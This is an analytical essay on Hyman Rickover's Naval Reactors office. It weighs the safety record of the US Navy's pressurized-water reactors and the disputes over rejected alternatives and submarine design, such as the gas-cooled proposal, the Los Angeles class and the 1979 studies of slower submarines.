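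Water fit the principle about operator action very well. When the turbine draws more steam, it takes more heat from the coolant, which returns to the reactor cooler and denser. Denser water slows more neutrons, so more uranium nuclei split and the power rises to meet the demand. If the reactor becomes too hot, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, and the power falls. Sodium hardly slows neutrons, so it cannot steady a reactor in this way, although other effects of heat, such as the expansion of the core, can help.

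The rules against untried systems and unproven materials favor whatever reactor the Navy already has, because engineers can prove a material only by using it. A land prototype can get around this problem, but only if the office agrees to pay for one.

### One office with the whole job

Rickover also argued that one office should be in charge so that it could be held responsible. Governments often give research, construction, training and repair to different officials, who can blame one another when something goes wrong. He told the subcommittee that shared responsibility "really means that no one is responsible." Naval Reactors kept all of this work together, and it could apply what it learned from one plant to every other plant in the fleet.

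Rickover wanted his engineers to give him technical advice without thinking about budgets or schedules. Duncan writes that Rickover called those matters "political" and weighed them himself. His engineers also stayed long enough to see how their decisions turned out. When he left, the heads of his office's twenty divisions had served in the program for an average of twenty years.

This arrangement relied heavily on one man's judgment, but he faced some outside checks. By 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviewed the safety of the Navy's nuclear ships.

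### What the Navy gained by staying with water

Because the Navy stayed with one type of reactor, its laboratories could spend decades improving the same kind of fuel. The Nautilus's first three cores ran for about 62,000, 90,000 and 140,000 miles. A Navy table in the hearings on *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970* compares the first cores of several kinds of ship with the replacements available around 1969.

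| Ship | Miles on first cores | Cost per mile | Miles expected from replacements | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, one reactor | 62,000 | $66 | 400,000 | $10 |
| Frigate, two reactors | 309,000 | $33 | 700,000 | $16 |
| Aircraft carrier, eight reactors | 207,000 | $343 | 935,000 | $85 |

The mileages for the replacement cores were forecasts, but the submarine core was expected to last more than six times as long, for $4.0 million instead of $4.1 million. American consumer prices had risen by about a third since the mid-1950s, so the core had become cheaper in real terms.

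Cores now last more than a million miles, according to an official handbook by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). Virginia-class submarines should need no refuelling in their planned 33-year service. The Navy is building Columbia-class missile submarines with cores meant to last more than forty years, and the program expects the new design to save over $40 billion.

Water-cooled reactors clearly had a lot of room for improvement in 1955. These figures cannot show whether another type would have improved as much.

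Building on earlier plants also probably saved the Navy the cost of another land prototype when it developed the S5W. The S5W was Westinghouse's fifth model of submarine reactor, and all five used water. Duncan's list of land prototypes has none for the S5W, even though it became the standard submarine reactor. The list also has none for the S6G, the plant of the large Los Angeles class. The office therefore seems to have required prototypes for new families of reactors but not for every model.

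### What the accident record counts

By the end of 2024, American nuclear ships had traveled more than 177 million miles, and the program's reactors had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Rickover told Congress in 1979 that there had never been "an accident involving a naval reactor," and Duncan makes the same claim for the period up to January 1982.

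The newest official report on radioactivity from the fleet, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), concludes that the ships and their bases have had no discernible effect on the environment. It also explains that a serious release would require the fuel to melt and the welded reactor system around it to break open. Many lesser failures, such as an emergency shutdown or a leaking valve, are far less severe.

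The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, both with S5W reactors. The Thresher sank off New England in April 1963 and the Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968, killing 228 people in total. Rickover made his claim after both losses, so he evidently did not count them as reactor accidents. Mueller and colleagues write that the fuel in a sunken reactor should stay intact because its metal covering corrodes by a few millionths of an inch a year.

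The Navy's court of inquiry thought that seawater had probably burst into the Thresher's engine room and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive to the surface. A shutdown protects the reactor, but it can leave a submarine without propulsion in an emergency. A record that counts only reactor damage and radiation harm leaves out this danger.

The official radiation figures are very good. Since 1971 the ships and their bases have together released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, which is less radioactivity than a submarine-sized volume of harbor water naturally contains. Naval Reactors compiles these figures itself, but the Environmental Protection Agency's independent surveys of American harbors have produced consistent results.

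The program's 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident also put a rough upper limit on the likely accident rate. If accidents occurred at a constant rate r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years would be e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. A rate above 3/7,600, or about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, is therefore unlikely. At that rate, the program's 97 reactors would have one accident about every twenty-six years. The true limit is less certain than this because reactors of the same design can share a fault that has not yet appeared.

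### The Columbia board's assessment

Naval Reactors received an outside endorsement after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's handling of safety with that of organizations it considered good models, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the program the Navy set up after the loss of the Thresher to prevent flooding in submarines. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. This authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

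The board's advice supports central control of safety requirements, but not necessarily the choice of a single design, because an authority that decides on waivers can oversee several designs at once. The board also wanted engineering to be more separate from budget and schedule than it was under Rickover, who controlled all three.

### Reactor type, training and inspection

Three Mile Island had a pressurized-water reactor, as did most of the Soviet submarines that suffered serious reactor accidents. Water cooling alone therefore cannot explain the U.S. Navy's safety record. Duncan blames Three Mile Island on the lack of the engineering standards and undivided responsibility that Rickover insisted on. He says the same of an accident that killed three men at a small Army reactor.

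Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that the total radiation dose to the Navy's workers and crews in 2025 was about 2 percent of the dose in 1966, the peak year. The Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships in 2025 and about three times as many in overhaul. Its ships used pressurized-water reactors in both years, so the drop must have come from changes in the plants' details and in how people worked on them. Keeping one reactor type may have helped, because the yards could keep refining the same procedures.

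Rickover's supporters also credit more than reactor type. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program attributes its success to strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservative design and operation, and high standards throughout. Rickover told the House subcommittee that training was at least as important as anything else in the program. Most of his testimony was about training operators, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's introduction to *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy*. Hendrie (1979), the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, singled out the discussion of training in his letter thanking Rickover for a copy.

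The training is demanding. Future operators now spend twenty-four weeks at Nuclear Power School and another twenty-four learning to run a working reactor. They then have to qualify again aboard their ship.

Rickover doubted that anyone could separate the causes. He told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down. The admiral asked for a copy of one Naval Reactors procedure for finding faulty equipment, but it did not solve his problem. Rickover thought each part of the program depended on all the others. Hewlett and Duncan began their history partly because they hoped to find his "magic formula," which Rickover and his staff had been unable to define.

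If Rickover was right, the record shows that the whole combination worked, but it cannot show that the Navy needed only one type of reactor. His rules on training and inspection did not depend on water cooling, so the same office could have applied them to a second type at greater cost. The case for strict central control of quality is therefore stronger than the case for a single reactor type.

The most direct way to separate the causes would be to compare different types of reactor under the same office. For this comparison, Naval Reactors had only the Seawolf's sodium plant and its prototype, which together ran for about four reactor-years. By the same formula, running that long without an accident would rule out only rates above about three accidents per four reactor-years, so the comparison is almost worthless.

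Researchers could learn more from minor faults than from accidents, because minor faults happen far more often. If they had a list of faults for each reactor design, sorted into errors of design, manufacture, maintenance and operation, they could see whether the number of faults depended more on the design or on the people who built and ran the reactor. They could also check whether faults became rarer after training or inspection changed but the reactor did not. The Navy keeps much of this engineering detail secret. Hewlett and Duncan had full access to the project's classified files but could not publish the technical detail in them.

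## The case that Naval Reactors shut out alternatives

Critics first point out that, because so much of the engineering was secret, few people outside Naval Reactors could check its judgments or notice if it rejected a good idea by mistake. Anyone who wanted the Navy to try another kind of reactor had to persuade the office that had designed the existing kind. That office also held the test data, directed the two most experienced laboratories, and advised both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission.

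Naval Reactors could have shut out alternatives without acting in bad faith. A National Academy of Sciences panel made the case politely in a July 1962 report to the Chief of Naval Operations, which Duncan quotes. The panel wrote that Naval Reactors had more practical experience of building reliable nuclear plants than any comparable group in the country, and that it had often been right when most experts were wrong. But a group that has grown up with a successful technology, the panel added, "is not usually the group best qualified to take the next major step forward." The panel wanted the Navy to give high priority to lighter plants, but nothing came of the report. Critics in the Navy, the Defense Department and industry expected something better to replace the successful pressurized-water reactor, much as the jet had replaced earlier aircraft engines.

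Rickover also chose many of the people who might have checked him. He interviewed every officer who applied for nuclear training, so every captain of a nuclear submarine was someone he had accepted. A retired submarine officer who admired Rickover's results writes in the foreword to Duncan's book that Rickover got rid of each possible successor as soon as one appeared. Company executives feared him because he controlled so much contract money.

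His office answered in a 1961 document that its designs rested on experience at sea. It had also looked at other reactors. In 1956 Knolls investigated a destroyer reactor that used an organic liquid both to carry heat and to slow neutrons, but the hoped-for advantages disappeared under closer study and experiment. Bettis studied a gas-cooled destroyer reactor in 1957 and found that it saved no weight. It also found serious drawbacks in a reactor that boils water inside the core.

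Rickover had therefore not ignored the alternatives. But both laboratories worked under his direction, and their studies did not come close to producing a working plant, which in 1948 he had called the only real test of a coolant.

### The gas-cooled proposal of 1955

General Electric tried to get around Rickover's office in 1955. Francis McCune, who ran the company's new atomic products division, proposed a study of reactors for surface ships to Admiral Albert Mumma, the chief of the Bureau of Ships. General Electric would do the study with Gibbs & Cox, a firm of naval architects, and Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard that had built destroyers for decades. McCune believed that companies could produce naval reactors and turbines commercially. General Electric would build nuclear facilities at its own expense and could then explore civilian uses without a government contract.

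Rickover objected mainly on technical grounds. He said the proposal treated the reactor as one more component that somebody would develop later. Everyone wanted a lighter, cheaper and more powerful plant, he argued, but engineers first had to find a sound principle that would make one possible. He also called the proposal "political," meaning that it was an attempt to win Navy contracts.

Rickover also had an interest in protecting his control of Knolls. In April 1956 McCune offered to pay a quarter of the study's cost if General Electric could choose the staff and direct the work alone. Rickover would never have agreed to that, and he accused the company of trying to move the best engineers at Knolls to its commercial projects.

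Mumma approved the study anyway. In July 1957, after a year of work, the three companies concluded that a gas-cooled reactor offered the best hope of a plant small and light enough for a large destroyer or frigate.

Gas is an attractive coolant for a ship's reactor. It cannot boil, so designers can heat it well beyond the temperatures possible with water, and the hot gas can turn a turbine directly, without a boiler. But gas carries heat poorly, which is why the submarine project had dropped it in 1950. At typical reactor temperatures, a cubic metre of water absorbs roughly a hundred times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of helium at 70 atmospheres. Heating the gas through a wider temperature range can make up part of the difference, but the reactor still needs powerful blowers and wide passages, which make it larger and so require a larger, heavier shield.

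According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover's staff easily refuted the companies' claim that their reactor would save a lot of weight. McCune and the naval architect William Francis Gibbs still took the proposal to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Defense. Mumma, Admiral Arleigh Burke (then Chief of Naval Operations) and two former Chiefs of Naval Operations encouraged them. Rickover did not manage to stop the project until late 1958, more than three years after McCune first raised it.

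Mumma and Burke were asking whether the Navy could rely on Rickover's judgment alone to decide which new ideas were technically possible. His staff were very good, but they were one group choosing the path for the whole Navy. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that he seemed to be right about the reactor, but that his absolute certainty did not persuade others that his office was open-minded. It was easy to suspect him of protecting a monopoly.

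The historians' technical verdict calls for some caution because they say in their preface that they were not specialists in engineering, and they relied heavily on the files of the office whose judgment they were assessing. They mention no independent engineers who examined the design, and nobody built it. The Navy's leaders had wanted a second opinion, but they had only Rickover's staff to tell them whether the one they got was sound. This supports the critics' complaint about how the Navy made the decision, but it gives little reason to think that gas would have worked better. Naval Reactors also needed three years to stop a study, so its control was not complete.

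### New plants from inside the office

Rickover's defenders reply that his office itself developed new kinds of plant, mostly to make submarines quieter. Radar does not work under water, but sound can travel as far as 2,000 miles, so noise can reveal a submarine's position.

A submarine's turbine works best at high speed and its propeller at low speed, so reduction gears connect them. These gears are among the loudest machines aboard. In October 1954, before the Nautilus had gone to sea, the Defense Department asked for a small reactor for a submarine that would lie in wait for enemy submarines. Rickover chose electric drive for this ship, the Tullibee. Its turbine turned a generator, which powered an electric motor that turned the propeller. The crew changed the ship's speed by changing the motor's speed. The electric drive was larger and heavier than the gears it replaced.

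The Commission gave the Tullibee's reactor to a third company, Combustion Engineering, to bring more of industry into the program. The Navy commissioned the Tullibee in November 1960, and she was its quietest nuclear submarine. She was meant to be the first of a large class, but the Thresher class was about to supersede her, and the Navy built no more. The Thresher's designers adopted her layout, with the sonar in the bow, far from the ship's own noise, and the torpedo tubes amidships.

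The Narwhal's reactor reduced the need for another noisy component, the main coolant pumps. Water leaving the core is hotter, and so less dense, than water returning from the steam generator. If the steam generator is above the core, the cooler water sinks and pushes the warmer water up, so the coolant circulates by itself. The pressure driving this natural circulation is Δρgh, where Δρ is the difference in density, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the steam generator above the core.

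This pressure is very small. For example, water at 260°C is about 50 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water at 290°C. Over a height of 3 metres, this difference produces about 1,500 pascals, or 1.5 percent of atmospheric pressure. A pump can supply hundreds of times as much. The designers therefore needed passages with very little resistance to flow, and they could not be sure that the water would keep circulating when the ship rolled and pitched.

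Bettis finished its first calculations in September 1956. Two years later Rickover asked the Commission for money to build a prototype. The commissioners were willing to order the parts that took longest to make, but thought the technical data too uncertain for a prototype and called for a review panel. In two meetings that September, Naval Reactors and Bettis won agreement that they knew enough to go ahead. In February 1959 Rickover said that people used to criticize him for not developing new reactors, and now that he was, the Commission was holding him up.

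The prototype in Idaho, which could simulate the motion of a ship, first ran in September 1965. The Narwhal joined the fleet in July 1969. It was the only ship of its class, but Duncan writes that the Navy could use its advances in later submarines without building another like it. Rickover had wanted the design mainly because he expected it to be simple, and at first he cared less about how quiet it would be.

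Rickover also wanted a faster electric-drive submarine to succeed the Tullibee. In 1966 Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, asked why the Navy needed one that would still be slower than the submarines it had. General Electric at first refused to bid for the machinery. It saw no market for it and complained that Naval Reactors tended to tighten specifications after work started. The company signed a contract in August 1967, after Rickover accepted a compromise on how it would do the work. The Defense Department approved the ship, later named the Glenard P. Lipscomb, in October 1968. Rickover had argued throughout that the value of electric drive could be judged only by operating a ship at sea.

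These ships are good evidence against the claim that he opposed new ideas, but not against the claim that he closed off other coolants, because all three had pressurized-water reactors. Electric drive changed how power reached the propeller, and natural circulation changed how water moved through the core. The National Academy panel wanted to find out whether a plant with another coolant would have been lighter, and neither change could show that.

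### Whether the reactor or the ship should come first

The largest dispute over Rickover's control concerned the attack submarines of the 1970s. The Thresher class and its successor, the Sturgeon class, had the same S5W reactor as the Skipjack but carried more equipment, so they were slower than it was. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *USS Los Angeles (SSN 688)* dates the first study of a faster submarine to November 1963. The following March, Rickover described the idea to the House Appropriations Committee. The growth of the Soviet submarine force alarmed him, and he wanted a ship that could escort fast surface ships as well as hunt submarines.

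Because of the cube rule, doubling the power in the same hull raises a submarine's speed by only about 26 percent. The power needed also rises with the hull's surface area, and a more powerful plant usually needs a larger hull. If the submarine becomes 50 percent larger, its surface area grows by about 31 percent, and the gain in speed falls to 15 percent. A designer can also keep the old plant and cut drag by a quarter, which raises the speed by 10 percent.

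In *A Further Comment on Cold War Submarines*, Norman Friedman writes that engineers who design machinery seek speed by adding horsepower, while naval architects refine the shape of the hull. He thinks the Los Angeles class reflected Rickover's preference for horsepower, though he found no clear evidence that Rickover was behind the original demand for more speed. A chronology from the Naval Reactors Historical Association, an organization of the office's former staff, suggests that he was.

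By August 1966 the Navy also wanted the fast submarine to carry an advanced new sonar, and it hoped to begin building a whole class in 1969. Rickover thought this was risky because neither the propulsion plant nor the sonar was ready. He proposed building one fast submarine with the new plant and continuing to build Sturgeons until the sonar was available. Duncan points out that this plan was cautious but made the reactor the main reason for each new type of submarine.

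The Defense Department under Robert McNamara preferred to begin with the whole ship. Its method, concept formulation, compared complete designs against the enemy threat and the state of each technology before anyone settled on a component. The ship's needs would then determine the reactor's size and power. The method would also have reduced Rickover's influence over new ship classes. Duncan, who is sympathetic to Rickover here, writes that concept formulation could lead to one study after another and leave nobody clearly responsible.

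In the late 1960s, Electric Boat formed its own group for such studies, called CONFORM. According to Bevins and Hasslinger, who both worked for the company, the group's earliest studies covered faster submarines, quieter mountings for machinery, and weapons carried outside the hull. The group also studied X-shaped stern fins and removing the tower on top of the hull, which would reduce drag and noise. Most of these ideas concerned the ship around the reactor, and the reactor program had no particular reason to look for them.

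In December 1967 James Nunan, an official in the Defense Department's research office, wrote that Rickover's ship was "the wrong boat, at the wrong time, for the wrong reasons." He argued that within two years the Navy could probably choose a submarine that was smaller, quieter and faster, needed fewer sailors and cost much less.

### How the Los Angeles class won

At the start of January 1968 McNamara decided not to build Rickover's fast submarine. His analysts had calculated that in a war the Soviet Union would lose about twenty-five submarines for every one the United States lost. They also reasoned from diminishing returns. If one missile has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, a second raises the chance to 75 percent and a third only to 87 percent, so eventually another missile costs more than it is worth. McNamara applied the same reasoning to submarines and set the nuclear attack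 force at sixty-nine, four more than the Navy already had in service, under construction or authorized.

Rickover heard of the decision on January 3. Two days later, a Soviet November-class submarine followed the nuclear-powered carrier Enterprise in the Pacific at a speed far above American estimates. The class had been in service since 1958.

On January 18 the office of John Foster, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, circulated a draft paper on its alternative submarine. It would have two natural-circulation reactors like the Narwhal's, lighter gears, two propellers turning in opposite directions, a hull closer to the ideal shape, and a smaller crew.

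Rickover's engineers found the plan unrealistic. The Narwhal was more than a year from joining the fleet, lighter gears would have to bear more stress, and an earlier attempt at counter-rotating propellers, on the submarine Jack, had not succeeded. Nobody had explained how a smaller crew would run the ship. Their objection was strong because the risks compound. If a design needs five advances and each has an 80 percent chance of working, all five will work only about a third of the time.

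The rejected ship would have used pressurized-water reactors that Rickover's own office had developed. The dispute was about who should design submarines and how much power they needed, so it is weak evidence of whether Naval Reactors was right to reject other coolants.

Rickover took his case to Congress. On January 23 he, two of his senior staff and a naval intelligence officer appeared before the House Armed Services Committee. The committee saw satellite photographs of Soviet shipyards and learned how fast the November had gone. In February the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for some of the Commission's research money to go to the new plant. According to the Los Angeles Times review of *Running Critical*, a book by the reporter Patrick Tyler, Rickover used congressional fears of Soviet naval superiority to force the submarine on his civilian superiors.

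The November's speed was real, so the fear had a basis. It was a reason to build a fast American submarine, which Foster's office also wanted, but it did not show which of the two designs was better. Foster told a Senate subcommittee in March that he wanted until June to study them. Duncan describes the senators, who had known Rickover for years, as hostile.

A panel of senior officers then endorsed Rickover's submarine on April 30. The Chief of Naval Operations had set up the panel on Rickover's recommendation. Its members knew nuclear attack submarines from experience, but officers of that force owed their entry into it to Rickover. In June Foster went to sea in the Dace, a Thresher-class submarine, and watched her crew use all their skill to keep a slight edge over a faster opponent. Later that month he recommended building Rickover's submarine, now as the first of a class. The Navy eventually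 built sixty-two, and the last entered service in 1996.

### What the critics say the Navy lost

The Los Angeles class gave up diving depth for speed. The officers' panel had looked for every way to save weight, and a submarine that does not dive as deep can have a lighter hull. Norman Polmar, in *Statement by Norman Polmar*, told the House in 1997 that the Navy had given up depth, among other sacrifices, to regain a few knots it had lost by using one plant in three earlier classes. He added that the first thirty-nine Los Angeles submarines could not lay mines or operate under ice. He thought the Navy had spent decades improving the engineering plant while the hull, sensors and weapons changed little.

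The Christian Science Monitor's *War beneath the surface*, another review of Tyler's book, reports that nearly all independent comparisons found Soviet submarines faster and able to dive deeper. It describes the two sides as about equal in quietness, which was the Americans' main claim to superiority. Friedman, however, believes that American submarines were much quieter for a very long time and that their sonar was far better because their computers were. The figures that would settle the disagreement are still secret.

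Other critics thought that fewer, better submarines were the wrong choice. A review in The New York Review of Books put the price of each Los Angeles-class submarine at more than $600 million in 1982. It said constant refinements, many of them Rickover's, had driven up the size and cost of attack submarines. Some people in the Navy wanted smaller nuclear submarines, or diesel-electric ones that would cost a quarter to a third as much. Government studies had looked at the cost of such alternatives in 1978 and 1979. Rickover had warned in 1967 that designing a single attack submarine for every mission would produce large, slow ships.

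The Trident missile submarine is the clearest case of a reactor coming before its ship. Duncan writes that around 1969 Bettis was developing a very powerful reactor for Rickover, who had no ship in mind for it. Rickover then became interested in the planned missile submarine, which would have had to be very large to carry the reactor. He argued that the reactor's power would make the submarine safer, because a heavy submarine that began to sink by accident could reach a fatal depth before a weaker plant stopped it. In 1971 the Navy settled on a new reactor, the S8G, which was less powerful than Rickover had wanted but much more powerful than the S5W. Duncan is not hostile to Rickover, so his account is strong evidence that reactor plans sometimes influenced the choice of ship.

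### How much Rickover controlled

The best-known accusation against Rickover's system comes from a Russian engineer. When Norman Polmar and K. J. Moore visited the Malachite design bureau in St. Petersburg for their book *Cold War Submarines*, the engineer told one of them that the Soviet Union had competition in submarine design while the Americans, in Rickover, "had Stalinism." Polmar and Moore repeat the remark in the Naval Submarine League's *Countering Counterpoint*, where they also quote their own warning that nobody may ever learn which country's approach was better.

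Friedman objects that the Soviet design bureaus mostly specialized and produced few rival designs for the same job. He adds that a single organization developed the Soviet submarine reactors. In a reply published by the Naval Submarine League, Polmar and Moore insist that the competition was relentless. They point out that both Malachite and its rival Rubin designed several kinds of submarine. But they don't address his claim about the reactors. If that claim is right, a country can have one reactor authority and still have competing submarine designs.

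Friedman also denies that Rickover had an "iron grip" on American submarines. When Rickover said he had designed a submarine, he meant her machinery; a separate group in the Bureau of Ships produced the basic designs. He also lost some important arguments. He opposed rafting, in which a flexibly mounted platform keeps machinery vibration from reaching the hull, but the Navy adopted it. Polmar and Moore also list arguments he lost, including his opposition to single-propeller nuclear submarines and to missile tubes in the Los Angeles class. Even so, they think he won the vast majority of his battles, and they credit his victories with the program's safety record.

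The formal division of work was consistent with both views. Duncan explains that Rickover controlled the entire propulsion system only in the first ship to use a new reactor. In later ships, other parts of the bureau could change everything outside the reactor systems, and they introduced some of the quieting methods he had resisted. When these methods worked, he supported them strongly. But for the fast submarine he claimed much more control. His office had to agree to any component or arrangement that affected the propulsion plant's requirements, space or shielding. Because space and weight are limited in a submarine, this covered many design decisions.

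Much of the published criticism comes from Polmar, who wrote *Cold War Submarines* with Moore, gave the 1997 testimony, and had earlier written a long biography of Rickover with Thomas Allen. These three sources are therefore not independent. Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, notes that the biography came out without Rickover's support and despite the threat of a lawsuit.

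The editor who reviewed *Cold War Submarines* for the Naval Submarine League accused the book of bias. In the League's *Response to Counterpoint*, he reports that he later counted forty-three entries for Rickover in the index and found that almost all put him, or people he had trained, on the wrong side of an argument. That count is consistent with bias, but also with Rickover having often been wrong.

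Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, Chief of Naval Operations in the early 1970s, said the Navy's first enemy was the Soviet Union and its second was Hyman Rickover. A reader's letter to the Naval Submarine League's magazine accuses Rickover of starving research on batteries, hull steel and non-nuclear engines. The writer, who had worked with Polmar and Moore, offers no documents. If the accusation is true, Rickover held back work well outside his own field.

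Polmar's most useful evidence is a list, attached to his testimony, of the nuclear submarine designs that each country produced. Counting the entries gives these totals.

| Years | American designs | Soviet designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1960 | 7 | 4 |
| 1961–1970 | 8 | 5 |
| 1971–1980 | 2 | 7 |
| 1981–1990 | 2 | 11 |

The variety of American submarine designs fell sharply after 1970, soon after the Los Angeles class was chosen. But Rickover led Naval Reactors from the first Nautilus studies until 1982, both before and after that decline. One office can evidently supply reactors for many kinds of submarine when the Navy orders them. The count of designs also includes modest variants, such as three versions of one Soviet missile submarine, and does not measure the quality of the designs.

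### Later attempts to get a second opinion

In the 1990s Congress looked outside the Navy for advice on the next attack submarine, which became the Virginia class. The House leadership and the Chief of Naval Operations agreed that the Navy would brief four advisers, including Polmar and John Foster, who had lost to Rickover in 1968. Polmar told the House that the new submarine was a good design but that the Navy should not yet build it in quantity. With the Soviet threat gone and plenty of Los Angeles-class submarines in service, he thought the Navy could build competing prototypes and try them at sea. Rickover had made much the same argument for electric drive.

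The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, later paid for its own submarine studies. In the early 2000s, its Tango Bravo program asked companies what kept nuclear submarines from being smaller and therefore cheaper. Electric Boat named the spherical sonar, the mechanical drive between turbine and propeller, the torpedo room and the size of the crew, according to Bevins and Hasslinger. The work led to a new bow for later Virginia-class submarines, with a different sonar and larger missile tubes. Electric Boat did not name the reactor, although other critics have questioned the reactor's highly enriched fuel. The company builds its submarines around plants that Naval Reactors controls, so it had little reason to propose a different plant.

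## Were the rejected options cheaper or better?

Critics and defenders of Naval Reactors agree that American submarines grew larger and more expensive, but disagree about whether the Navy passed over anything better. The Navy's studies of slower submarines give some evidence on cost. Soviet submarines and civilian power stations have used other coolants, and their experience can be compared. The dispute over uranium fuel continues, and the Navy could still adopt the alternative.

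### What a slower submarine would have saved

In May 1978, after a request from the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Secretary of the Navy ordered a search for attack submarines that would cost much less than the Los Angeles class and still do the job. David Mann, the assistant secretary for research, engineering and systems, ran the search, called the Submarine Alternatives Study. It mainly compared submarines with different top speeds, because a slower submarine needs a smaller power plant. A subcommittee summarized the results in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on United States Nuclear-Powered Attack Submarine Program* (1979).

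Mann told the subcommittee that the cost per ton of building a submarine had stayed fairly constant over the years. It did not depend on the submarine's size, and moderate design changes made little difference. Better building methods could save some money, but large savings required a smaller ship. The study estimated that a slower submarine would cost 30 percent less, which is plausible because a Sturgeon-class submarine displaced about a third less than a Los Angeles-class one.

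The Chief of Naval Operations decided that none of the candidates combined a low price with adequate performance. In December 1978 he started a second study, the Fleet Attack Submarine Study, which compared an improved Sturgeon with two improved versions of the Los Angeles. It was unfinished when the subcommittee held its hearings in the autumn of 1979. Mann expected the cheaper submarine to cost 25 to 30 percent less than a Los Angeles and to be more effective than the original Sturgeon. The improvements would make every candidate a few knots faster, so the Sturgeon type would still be slower than the Los Angeles by about the same margin.

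Such a submarine is a bargain only if it can do enough of a fast submarine's work. If it costs a fraction s less, the price of one fast submarine buys 1/(1 − s) slow ones, so each slow one must do at least 1 − s of a fast one's work. The table also applies this calculation to diesel-electric submarines, using price estimates from The New York Review of Books.

| Cheaper submarine | Saving on each | What the same money buys | Value each must have, compared with the expensive one |
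|---|---|---|---|
| Slower nuclear, low estimate | 25 percent | 4 instead of 3 | 75 percent |
| Slower nuclear, high estimate | 30 percent | 10 instead of 7 | 70 percent |
| Diesel-electric | 67 to 75 percent | 3 or 4 instead of 1 | 25 to 33 percent |

According to the subcommittee, the Navy's studies indicated that a force of slower submarines would cost more than an equally effective force of Los Angeles submarines. The analysts must therefore have judged a slow submarine to be less than about 70 percent as effective as a fast one. The subcommittee published no scores, so an outsider cannot tell how close the result was.

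The break-even values also include only the purchase price. A slow submarine needs about as many sailors as a fast one, so a larger fleet of slow submarines would need more sailors. If crews and upkeep made up half of a fast submarine's lifetime cost and were the same for a slow one, a 30 percent lower purchase price would reduce the lifetime cost by only 15 percent. Each slow submarine would then have to be worth 85 percent of a fast one to break even.

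A single percentage also leaves out large differences between missions. A submarine that cannot keep up with an aircraft carrier cannot escort it, however many the Navy has. Rickover gave the subcommittee another example of the value of speed. A submarine that escapes at speed v could, after a time t, be anywhere in a circle of area πv²t². After 20 minutes, a 25-knot submarine could be anywhere in 218 square miles and a 30-knot one anywhere in 314. Rickover called this roughly a 50 percent increase, though it is 44 percent.

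The number of submarines matters more for other missions, because seven submarines cannot watch ten straits at once. The Navy wanted at least ninety attack submarines, and Mann doubted that it could afford enough of the Los Angeles class. He thought the Los Angeles submarines that Congress had already authorized could handle the high-speed escort work. Rickover replied that nobody could promise the Navy more submarines if it chose cheaper ones, because the shipbuilding program kept changing. If he was right, the country would have had the same number of submarines, but less capable ones. His argument was a prediction about budgets, though, and did not show that the slower submarine was a worse design.

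### How far to trust the 1979 comparison

The analysis left out several missions that favor speed. Vice Admiral Charles Griffiths, who oversaw submarine warfare on the Navy staff, listed escorting fast surface ships, attacking land targets with cruise missiles, laying mines, following enemy submarines and dodging torpedoes. Speed matters more in some of these than others, but the subcommittee was probably right that including them would have helped the Los Angeles class.

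The studies also left out most of what the critics wanted to try. Every candidate had the same weapons, sensors, diving depth and noise at a given speed. Most of the candidates the subcommittee described were versions of the Sturgeon or the Los Angeles. The exception was a "base line" submarine with no backup equipment, and Griffiths said he would not want to go to sea in it. The comparison therefore could not show what the Navy would gain from a different hull shape or a deeper-diving submarine.

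The subcommittee was not neutral either. It wanted Congress to order three or four submarines a year instead of one, and it began its hearings because reports that the Navy might build slower submarines had alarmed it. Its strongest evidence is the testimony of Mann, who seemed to favor the cheaper submarine but agreed that none of the alternatives in his study was preferable to the Los Angeles. He had found that the Navy could have a much less effective submarine for much less money, or a fairly effective one for slightly less.

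The Navy later accepted a trade much like the one it had resisted in 1979. In 1994 a panel under Vice Admiral J. Guy Reynolds reviewed the design that became the Virginia class and compared it with the Seawolf class of the 1990s, which shares only a name with the sodium-cooled submarine. Reynolds wrote in an article for the Naval Submarine League that the new design gave up speed and weapons to save money, and that a top speed of at least 28 knots was enough. The new submarine would be as quiet as the Seawolf class, so it could attack from farther away and would have less need to flee.

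The panel estimated that the new program would cost about 30 percent less. Its figures for development and the first three ships come to $10.5 billion for the new class and $14.5 billion for the Seawolf class, a saving of 27 percent. Without development costs, the three new ships were only 21 percent cheaper, and the Navy had already spent much of the Seawolf's development money. The new class cost $4.7 billion to develop and saved an average of about $500 million on each of its first three ships. At that rate, the savings would cover the development cost after about nine ships, and the Navy has ordered many more than that.

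The 1994 decision shows that the best speed depended on the threat and on the rest of the submarine. It does not prove that the 1979 decision was wrong, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and quieting had improved in between. The panel was not entirely independent of Naval Reactors, since one member, William Wegner, had been Rickover's deputy.

Since all of these submarines had pressurized-water reactors, the comparisons cannot show whether another coolant would have produced the same speed more cheaply.

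### Soviet submarines cooled by lead and bismuth

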